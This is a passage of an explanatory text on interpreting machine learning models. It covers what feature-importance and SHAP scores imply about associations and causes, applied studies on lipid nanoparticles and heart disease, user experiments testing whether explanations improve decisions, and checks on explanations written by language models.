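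A score of zero is harder to interpret than a nonzero one. The model may have missed the feature, or using it may not reduce the loss, as when a marker affects how much recovery times vary but not their average. A zero score implies that the feature is irrelevant only if the model is optimal for logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy. With that loss, the improvement from adding a feature equals its mutual information with the outcome given the features already known. This is zero only if the feature and the outcome have no association given those other features.

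In the table, "optimal" means optimal for squared error or logarithmic loss, and "log-optimal" means optimal for logarithmic loss.

| Score | A nonzero score implies | Provided that | Zero implies no such association, provided that |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Marginal association | The feature is independent of the others given the outcome | The model is log-optimal, and the feature is independent of the others both overall and given the outcome |
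| One feature alone (LOCI) | Marginal association | The models are optimal | The models are log-optimal |
| CFI | Association given all other features | No condition on the model | The model is log-optimal |
| LOCO | Association given all other features | Both models are optimal | Both models are log-optimal |
| RFI relative to a set $G$ | Association given $G$ | The feature is independent of the remaining features given $G$ and the outcome | The model is log-optimal, and the feature is independent of the remaining features given $G$, with and without the outcome |
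| Conditional SAGE | Association given at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set | The model is optimal | The model is log-optimal |

Ewald and colleagues give no such rule for marginal SAGE values. They also admit that it is virtually impossible to be certain that a model is optimal. Large automated ensembles may come closest, but Ewald and colleagues worry about drawing conclusions from models that allow almost unrestricted interactions. A clearly positive CFI is therefore the safest of these findings, provided the analyst trusts the replacement values, while a zero needs the most additional evidence.

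### A simulation with known answers

Ewald and colleagues tested these rules on simulated data with five features. Three of them, $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$, are independent with variance 1. The feature $x_2$ is an almost exact copy of $x_1$, and $x_4$ is a slightly noisier copy of $x_3$. The outcome is

$$Y=x_4+x_5+x_4x_5+\varepsilon$$

So $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated to $Y$, while $x_3$ is associated with it only through $x_4$. They trained a linear model with all pairwise interactions and a random forest on 7,000 cases, and computed the scores on 3,000 others. Both models were highly accurate, with $R^2$ values of 0.997 and 0.994.

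PFI still assigned importance to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the linear model because the model's terms $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$ stop cancelling after shuffling. This alone raises the squared error by 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26, when the model's original error was only 0.01. PFI also missed $x_3$, presumably because the models used $x_4$ instead. LOCI correctly found that $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are each associated with $Y$. With the best possible models, their LOCI scores would be 1.00, 1.01 and 1.00, so LOCI can't distinguish $x_3$ from the two features that actually produce $Y$.

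CFI and LOCO picked out only $x_5$. Ewald and colleagues count this as correct, but strictly speaking $x_4$ is also conditionally associated with $Y$, since $x_3$ doesn't determine it completely. With the best possible models, $x_4$ has a LOCO of about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for $x_5$. On a chart scaled to the top feature, its bar would be 1 percent as long and look like zero. Yet leaving out $x_4$ would triple the lowest achievable error, from 0.01 to 0.03. A scientist who read the chart as a list of causes would miss $x_4$, which is one of the two features in the formula.

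### The bicycle rentals again

The same rules help interpret the real bicycle data, where PFI and LOCO ranked the 12 features of a random forest differently. Ewald and colleagues conclude from LOCO that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated with rentals given the other features. The features at the top of the PFI ranking may rank high because they share information with other features, and PFI alone can't show that they are associated with rentals at all. Neither ranking identifies the single most important feature of the process, because the two measures concern different associations.

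Even the conclusion from LOCO is less secure than it sounds, because it requires the forest to be optimal with and without each feature, which is unlikely for a forest with default settings. The list also leaves out humidity and the days since 2011, although both are among LOCO's top six features in the same paper.

An analyst could test a conditional association more directly with the generalised covariance measure, a test described by Raskutti and colleagues. She would predict both the rentals and the temperature from the other 11 features, then check whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If they are, and both predictions are good, temperature carries information about rentals that the other features don't. There may still be a nonlinear association if the errors aren't correlated.

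### Why a ranking doesn't say what to change

A feature can be important for prediction but useless as a target for action. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a study that predicted household wealth, in which a region's brightness at night was one of the most important features. Nobody would conclude that adding lights makes households richer. The share of 4G users was also near the top, and there the same mistake is easier to make because it sounds like something a government might reasonably change.

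A predictive model can sometimes help to estimate a causal effect, but only with causal knowledge from outside the model. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that partial dependence has the same formula as a standard method of adjusting for confounding:

$$\mathbb E\big[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=x)\big]=\mathbb E_{X_{-j}}\Big[\mathbb E\big[Y\mid X_j=x,\,X_{-j}\big]\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the partial dependence curve of the best predictor for squared error. The two sides are equal if the other features satisfy the backdoor criterion. Roughly, those features must account for everything that influences both $X_j$ and the outcome, and $X_j$ must not affect any of them. In the earlier example, salt raises the risk of stroke only through blood pressure. If the model includes blood pressure, the curve for salt is flat, and a doctor who took it as the causal effect would wrongly conclude that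 eating less salt doesn't lower the risk. The data alone don't show which features to include.

*Causal Shapley values* bring such knowledge into the explanation of a single prediction. As Raskutti and colleagues describe them, they use the Shapley rule with

$$V(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

which is the expected prediction if someone sets the features in $S$ to the applicant's values and lets the others respond. The analyst therefore needs to know which features affect which.

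In the earlier example, the lender's model is $f$ = 2 × debt + missed payments, and the applicant has a debt of 1 and a value of 2 for credit cards. If having more cards leads people to borrow more, setting her cards to 2 raises her expected debt to 1.6, and the causal Shapley values are 0.4 for debt and 1.6 for cards, the same as under conditional SHAP. If people instead open cards because they are in debt, setting her cards doesn't change her expected debt, and the values are 2 for debt and 0 for cards, the same as under interventional SHAP. Both causal explanations fit the correlation of 0.8 equally well, so the lender can't use these data to choose between them.

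These values also describe effects on the lender's prediction, so they don't show whether the applicant would be more likely to repay if she cut up her cards. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature gets 0 if setting it never changes the expected prediction, whatever other features are set. But a feature can also get 0 when setting it does change the expected prediction. In the first story, an applicant with a debt of 1 and a value of 2.5 for cards gets 0 for debt, because setting debt adds 2 if cards haven't been set yet and subtracts 2 if they have.

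### Causes in a genetic experiment

Experiments can remove much of this uncertainty, but researchers still have to decide which effect they mean. Raskutti and colleagues discuss experiments in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene at a time and record how the other genes' activity changes. Researchers then train models that use the targeted gene to predict these changes.

Interfering with a cell may cause some of the same changes in gene activity whichever gene biologists target. A model that learns only this shared response can seem accurate even though it makes the same prediction whichever gene was targeted. To detect this, researchers can compare the model with the best constant prediction. They should include only treated cells, since otherwise the model could do better than the constant prediction just by distinguishing treated cells from untreated ones.

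To find out whether gene A affects gene B, researchers can compare B's activity in cells where they suppressed A with its activity in untreated cells. If the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, a difference is a causal effect. But A may act on B only through a third gene. To look for a direct effect, researchers compare treated and untreated cells in which all the other genes have the same activity, and the difference may then disappear.

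In this example, Raskutti and colleagues reserve "causal" for the direct effect, which they consider closer to the goal of drug targeting. That is narrower than their general definition, under which A causes B in both cases. A drug developer who only needs B's activity to fall might accept an indirect effect. The direct effect is also harder to establish, because even if the biologists assigned the treatment at random, cells with matching activity in the other genes may differ in unmeasured ways that affect B.

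### Two applied studies

Lipid nanoparticles are tiny fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, as in some COVID-19 vaccines. Most of those injected into the blood end up in the liver, and researchers would like to send them to other organs. Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected 476 formulations from 81 publications and described each by 808 features of its composition and chemistry. They trained three models to predict whether the signal from a formulation would be strongest in the liver or elsewhere. The AUC on test data was 0.839 for logistic regression, 0.866 for a random forest and 0.874 for XGBoost.

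They ranked the features in each model by average absolute SHAP value, then took the median of each feature's three ranks. Four of the top seven features were:

| Feature | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ionizable lipid | 59 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of sterol | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Lowest electrotopological state of the ionizable lipid | 148 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
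| Complexity of the ionizable lipid | 735 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Mehradfar and colleagues report substantial agreement among the models' top features, but the ranks in this table differ widely. Logistic regression put molecular complexity in a large tie for last place. The median of three ranks does not depend on how far the outlying rank is from the other two, so complexity would have had the same median if logistic regression had ranked it tenth. The two models that agree are both built from decision trees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

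The test scores support the claim that these features predict where a formulation goes, at least for formulations like those in the dataset. The researchers split the data at random by formulation, and one publication contributed 65 formulations. The test set therefore probably included formulations closely related to those in the training set, and the models may do worse on a new laboratory's lipids. Holding out whole publications would have been a better test.

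The study also supports the claim that a short list of features is enough for the tree-based models. With only the top 20 features, the forest's AUC was still 0.866, although logistic regression's fell to 0.724. Many chemical descriptors overlap, so a different 20 might do as well. The claim that the ionizable lipid's chemistry dominates is true of the SHAP scores. To show that it also matters most for accuracy, the researchers could have removed all of each ingredient's descriptors together and retrained the models.

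The design advice is a causal claim. For example, Mehradfar and colleagues suggest using more ionizable lipid and less PEGylated lipid (lipid with a polymer attached) to reach organs other than the liver. They describe their chemical findings as guidance rather than direct evidence of causality, which SHAP can't provide. An outside experiment they cite gives better support, because it kept the ingredients the same and changed only their proportions. Raising the ionizable lipid from 36.3 to 54.5 percent, while cutting cholesterol from 59.9 to 39.9 percent, lowered the liver's share of protein expression from 60.8 to 47.9 percent and raised the lungs' share from 2.3 to 21.4 percent. So composition affects where the particles act. But the proportions have to add up to 100 percent, so the experiment can't show whether the extra ionizable lipid or the reduced cholesterol was responsible.

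Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers. They trained a random forest to recognise coronary artery disease in 1,189 patients from 11 features. The forest's impurity scores and the coefficients of a logistic regression both gave high importance to chest pain and to the slope of the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace. They take this agreement as a sign of internal consistency within the dataset, and say that the explanations describe associations the model has learned, not causes. The analysis supports about that much. They didn't hold out any test data, so we don't know how well the forest predicts for new patients. Both models would also share any flaw in the records they were trained on.

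### Can explaining a model support scientific claims?

Critics think much of this practice rests on a faulty inference. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't by itself establish how the phenomenon is structured, though it can support candidate hypotheses that have outside corroboration.

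*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that importance scores based on associations can at best suggest hypotheses, and may mislead people into thinking they have causal insight. A stronger claim would need evidence about causal structure and about whether the relationship holds in other environments. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) adds that importance scores can be arbitrary if they depend on unrealistic inputs.

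Freiesleben and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their claims to associations, reject unrealistic inputs and want scientists to audit a model repeatedly before learning from it. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can establish even an association without outside help.

In principle, a feature ranking can support conclusions about the world. If a model is close to the best predictor, and the explanation method gives similar results for similar models, its result will be close to the truth. PFI fails the second condition when features are correlated. The linear model with $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$ was almost perfect on real cases, but its PFI scores for those features were far from the best predictor's scores of zero.

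The critics have a point about the first condition, because a test score doesn't show how close a model is to the best possible one. Even the best predictor makes some errors, since the features rarely determine the outcome completely. A model that explains 60 percent of the variance might be nearly optimal, or it might be missing something important. The records can also differ from what the scientist wants to study. For example, even a perfect model of the pneumonia data would have rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

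Outside evidence is therefore useful even for a claim about an association, and it is essential for a causal claim. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to compute the quantity of interest. They see the strongest case for using a model where features are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) supports explainable AI in science, but it also warns that explainable AI can create false knowledge, and it relies on human experts to interpret the results.

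Liu and Yu propose that social scientists use interpretable models to find relationships that predict new cases, then test those relationships with established causal methods. They argue that a real causal relationship should help to predict new cases, and that researchers in public administration rarely check whether it does. This check is useful for theories that claim large effects. A failure to predict is weaker evidence against a small effect, or against a cause like salt, whose influence is already visible in another feature.

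## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can be accurate and stable and still fail because its readers misunderstand it. An analyst working alone can check a ranking on a computer, but finding out whether a doctor or a lender can use it takes an experiment with people.

### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests into three levels. In an application-grounded test, the real users do their real task. For a model meant to help with diagnosis, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts their errors. The test gives direct evidence about that task, but it is expensive, and its results may not carry over to another disease. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanation with one written by a human expert.

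A human-grounded test gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. Researchers might show them an explanation and a new case, then ask what the model will predict. Researchers can recruit hundreds of lay people cheaply, so this kind of test suits general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure, but it can't show that an explanation would help doctors make better diagnoses.

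A functionally grounded test involves no people. The researcher chooses a numerical proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the length of a rule list or the fidelity of a surrogate, and shows that her method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a test most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure she uses. It can also be reasonable when a method is immature or an experiment with people would be unethical.

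### What to measure

The simplest outcome to measure is how well people can predict the model's output, which is called simulation. Studies can also measure whether people notice when the model is wrong, and whether they show appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The most important outcome is usually whether people make better decisions.

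Researchers need to measure separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while these rates change. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, people follow it in 90 percent of the cases where it is right and 60 percent of those where it is wrong, so they make 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. With an explanation, those rates rise to 95 and 85 percent, and people make 76 + 3 = 79 correct decisions. Their accuracy has hardly changed, but they now catch only three of the model's 20 errors instead of eight.

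To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare people who see the model's predictions with the explanation to people who see the same predictions without it. If the comparison group has no model at all, the predictions alone might account for any improvement.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether having few features or showing the weights makes a model easier to use, as most people expect. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the selling prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear regression.

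The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, which made four groups, and a fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the first four groups differed only in how the model was presented.

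After ten practice apartments with feedback, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was far too high.

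People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights, including the bathroom weight that inflated the model's price, stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

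A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction, and then revised their estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far they moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

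Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.4. Again, the presentation made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments. But this time, seeing the model's weights didn't make people worse at correcting its large errors.

The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that making their own estimate first had prevented this. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but the difference disappeared when there was one.

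Visible graphs did help researchers find the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, but those researchers had plenty of time to examine the model itself, while the participants in this study had to price one apartment after another. The participants also received a flat $2.50 however well they did. A readable model may therefore help an expert audit it before use but not help someone catch its errors during routine work. A plain warning that a case is unusual may be more useful then than the weights.

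### Data scientists reading importance plots

Trained people may do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used plots from an additive model, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. All had a printed tutorial.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. As a result, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One participant wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three participants noticed that two features recorded the same information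 about education, which splits the importance between them, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top and the most important at the bottom. These people were rightly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanations as people who saw the real plots, and just as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, though few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

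People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less mental effort. One of the researchers, Harsha Nori, had helped create the additive-model software, but the team had preregistered this comparison.

Neither study had a group without any plots, so neither could show whether the plots did more good than harm. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. In the study, 119 practitioners received a programming notebook with data on Titanic passengers and a model that predicts who survived. One group had only the usual tools for exploring data and models. Two groups also had static plots, from an additive model or from SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google.

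The practitioners answered questions such as which small change to a passenger's record would reverse the prediction. For one first-class passenger aged 37, changing the age to 70 wouldn't reverse it, though that answer sounds plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive. People with static plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Kaur and colleagues think the plots encouraged people to stop at the first answer that seemed good enough. The dashboards, meant to make people think harder, took more mental effort and didn't solve the problem.

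### Tests with professionals at work

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues obtained a much better result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Workers in a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each image. Everyone saw a quality score from a model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that highlighted the suspicious parts of the board. Across 9,600 assessments, the workers with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better (95 percent interval, 3.3 to 12.0).

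In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps improved their performance by 4.7 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.3. In both experiments, the comparison groups saw the same scores without heatmaps, so the gain came from the heatmaps.

A heatmap shows an inspector where to look, so she can check the spot herself. A bar chart of SHAP values for a suspicious payment is harder to use this way. It may show that the amount and the time of day raised the risk score, but looking at the amount again doesn't settle whether the payment is fraudulent.

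*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested such bar charts with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from a real fraud-detection system and from four public datasets on credit, income and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The versions differed only in how they filled in the missing features, and each appeared as a bar chart with short reasons in words.

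None of the eight versions produced a detectable improvement in accuracy. The largest estimated improvement came from a version that draws each missing feature separately, which multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. For an analyst who is right 80 percent of the time without help, that interval corresponds to being right about 77 to 87 percent of the time with it. The study doesn't rule out a useful improvement, but it gives no good reason to expect one.

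Several versions did make people more confident. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 percent, the largest increase. Interventional SHAP raised them by 11 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The result for conditional SHAP is worrying because the method can give credit to features that the model ignores. More confidence without more accuracy can also make people less likely to question a wrong prediction.

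### Why the results conflict

| Study | Users | Explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Lay people | Visible weights | Same predictions, hidden weights | Better simulation with two features, but often worse at correcting large errors |
| Kaur and colleagues (2024) | Machine learning practitioners | Static plots | Usual tools only | Faster but less accurate |
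| Senoner and colleagues | Factory workers and radiologists | Heatmaps | Same scores, no heatmap | 7.7 and 4.7 points better |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Fraud analysts and others | Shapley bar charts | No explanation | No detectable gain in accuracy, often more confidence |

The kind of task probably explains the pattern better than expertise does, since professionals took part in both the best result and one of the disappointing ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests looking at how much an explanation adds to what the person already knows. It reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with a model's help. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts. Explanations helped little with deciding whether a text was positive or negative, because they offered hardly any information that people lacked.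 The paper recommends first running a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

The same idea fits the other experiments. An inspector with ten seconds may miss a small fault that the heatmap would highlight. But someone pricing an apartment already has the model's prediction, and the weights that produced it contain no other facts about the apartment.

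The broadest evidence on classification tasks comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. On average, people who saw a model's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw predictions without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that score features, show similar examples or give counterfactuals.

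Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Some of the studies also found that clinicians trusted a system less after it explained wrong advice. That is a good outcome, although it would count as a failure in a study where trust was the goal.

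For data in named columns, there is less evidence, and it conflicts. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an income-prediction task in which feature-based explanations tended to make people follow wrong predictions more often. In a stock-trading task, people over-relied on a confident but wrong model more often when they saw examples than when they saw features. We can't assume that a bar chart of feature scores will improve decisions, so an organisation that wants to use one for that should test it on its own task.

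### Narrow objectives and broad claims

Critics of the field think such tests come too late, if at all. Researchers typically design a method to do well on a narrow technical objective, such as fidelity or a set of axioms, and then present it as a way to debug models or build trust. Usually, nobody has tested whether doing well on that objective helps with either purpose. The critics would prefer to treat explanation methods like medical instruments, each with a specific use. An X-ray is good for finding fractures and a heart monitor for finding an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient.

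On this view, researchers and users should first agree on a specific problem, such as finding out whether an image classifier recognises tennis rackets by the players holding them. The researchers can then train some models with this fault and some without, and check whether the explanations differ. If they do, data scientists try to pick out the faulty models using only the explanations. Comparing the explanations first takes little effort and can rule out a useless method before anyone recruits participants.

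The fraud study supports the critics. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed the usual technical measures for each explanation, including how few features it concentrated on and how quickly the model became uncertain when they removed the top-ranked features. None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. These results show that the technical scores are a poor substitute for asking users, but not that short explanations are worse, since confidence isn't the same as good judgement.

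Bordt and colleagues interpret the poor results with users differently. They see explanations as statistics, which take training to use, so they expect most methods to be useful mainly to experts. If that is right, the fact that lay people fail to understand SHAP is not an objection to it, just as regression is not flawed because lay people can't read a regression table. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which people can interpret without special knowledge.

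This is a fair reply to the experiments with lay people, but not to those with data scientists, who had the general training and still misread the plots. The comparison with statistics isn't very reassuring either, since scientists often misread p-values. Analysts probably need specific training in each method, including practice on models with known faults. The critics and Bordt and colleagues agree that a method should come with a specific question it can be used to answer.

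A lender can follow both pieces of advice. Its analysts can use SHAP to examine the model, provided someone has tested whether they interpret the SHAP output correctly. The lender can give the applicant a plain statement of the reasons for its decision and a counterfactual.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of scores into a paragraph for someone who can't read a bar chart. It can also introduce errors that weren't in the table. Take the loan applicant whose interventional SHAP values were 2 for debt, 1.5 for missed payments and 0 for the number of credit cards. A language model might write:

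> Your application was refused mainly because of your high debt. Your large number of credit cards also counted against you. Paying off some of your debt would make you a more reliable borrower.

The first sentence matches the scores. The second is false because the lender's model doesn't use the number of cards. The text also leaves out missed payments, the second-largest reason. The last sentence is a causal claim about the applicant, which SHAP values can't support.

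A program can catch the first kind of error. For each feature the text mentions, it extracts the direction, rank and any number, and compares them with the table. It can also check that no important feature is missing. If a second language model does the extraction, the analyst should test it on texts with known errors.

Invented reasons are harder to catch, because a table of scores contains no reasons to compare them with. People also invent reasons. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues decided that the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit assets. A language model can produce such reasons for every feature, even when someone has scrambled the ranking. The safest approach is to let the language model rephrase only what the table contains, and to have a person who knows the subject add any reasons separately, with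 sources.

Even accurate written explanations may not improve decisions. The fraud analysts saw written reasons next to every bar chart, and their accuracy didn't detectably improve. A fair test would compare people who see only the prediction with people who also see the bar chart or the text. It should include enough wrong predictions to show whether fluent text makes people accept them.

### What to put in a report to users

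A reader who gets only a bar chart has to guess what the bars mean. The analyst can prevent much of this by stating what she asked, what she examined and how sure she is. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its tests it could stop running without making its diagnostic model much worse. A short report, with invented figures, might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | If we stop running a test and retrain the model without it, how many more patients will the model misdiagnose? |
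| Object | The training procedure (a random forest with fixed settings), which we ran on 25 different samples of our patients. The results are not about one particular forest. |
| Measure | The rise in misdiagnoses per 1,000 new patients when we leave out the test (LOCO). With all the tests, the model misdiagnoses 120. |
| Uncertainty | Without the heart trace, it misdiagnoses 18 more, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 26. Without the blood pressure reading, it misdiagnoses 15 more, with an interval from 7 to 23. |
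| Ties | We can't tell which of these two matters more. The two inflammation tests can replace each other. Leaving out either one adds 2 misdiagnoses, but leaving out both adds 21. |
| What not to conclude | The figures don't show what causes the disease, whether treating a high value would help, or why the model gave a particular patient her diagnosis. |

The question comes first because it determines the method, and it should use the hospital's own words. "Misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients" means more to a manager than a rise in logarithmic loss. Without the entry on ties, a manager who saw only the separate scores might mistakenly cancel both inflammation tests.

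A report on a decision about one person needs different entries. The object being explained is the model that made the decision, and the analyst also has to state the comparison group, because the main reason for the loan applicant's result changed with it.

Before sending out the report, the analyst can try it on a few of the people who will use it. She might ask the hospital's managers whether they could cancel one inflammation test, whether they could cancel both, and whether a drug that lowers inflammation would prevent the disease. The correct answers are that cancelling one would make the model's predictions only slightly worse, that cancelling both would make them much worse, and that the report contains no evidence about the drug. If several managers think it does, she needs to rewrite the report.
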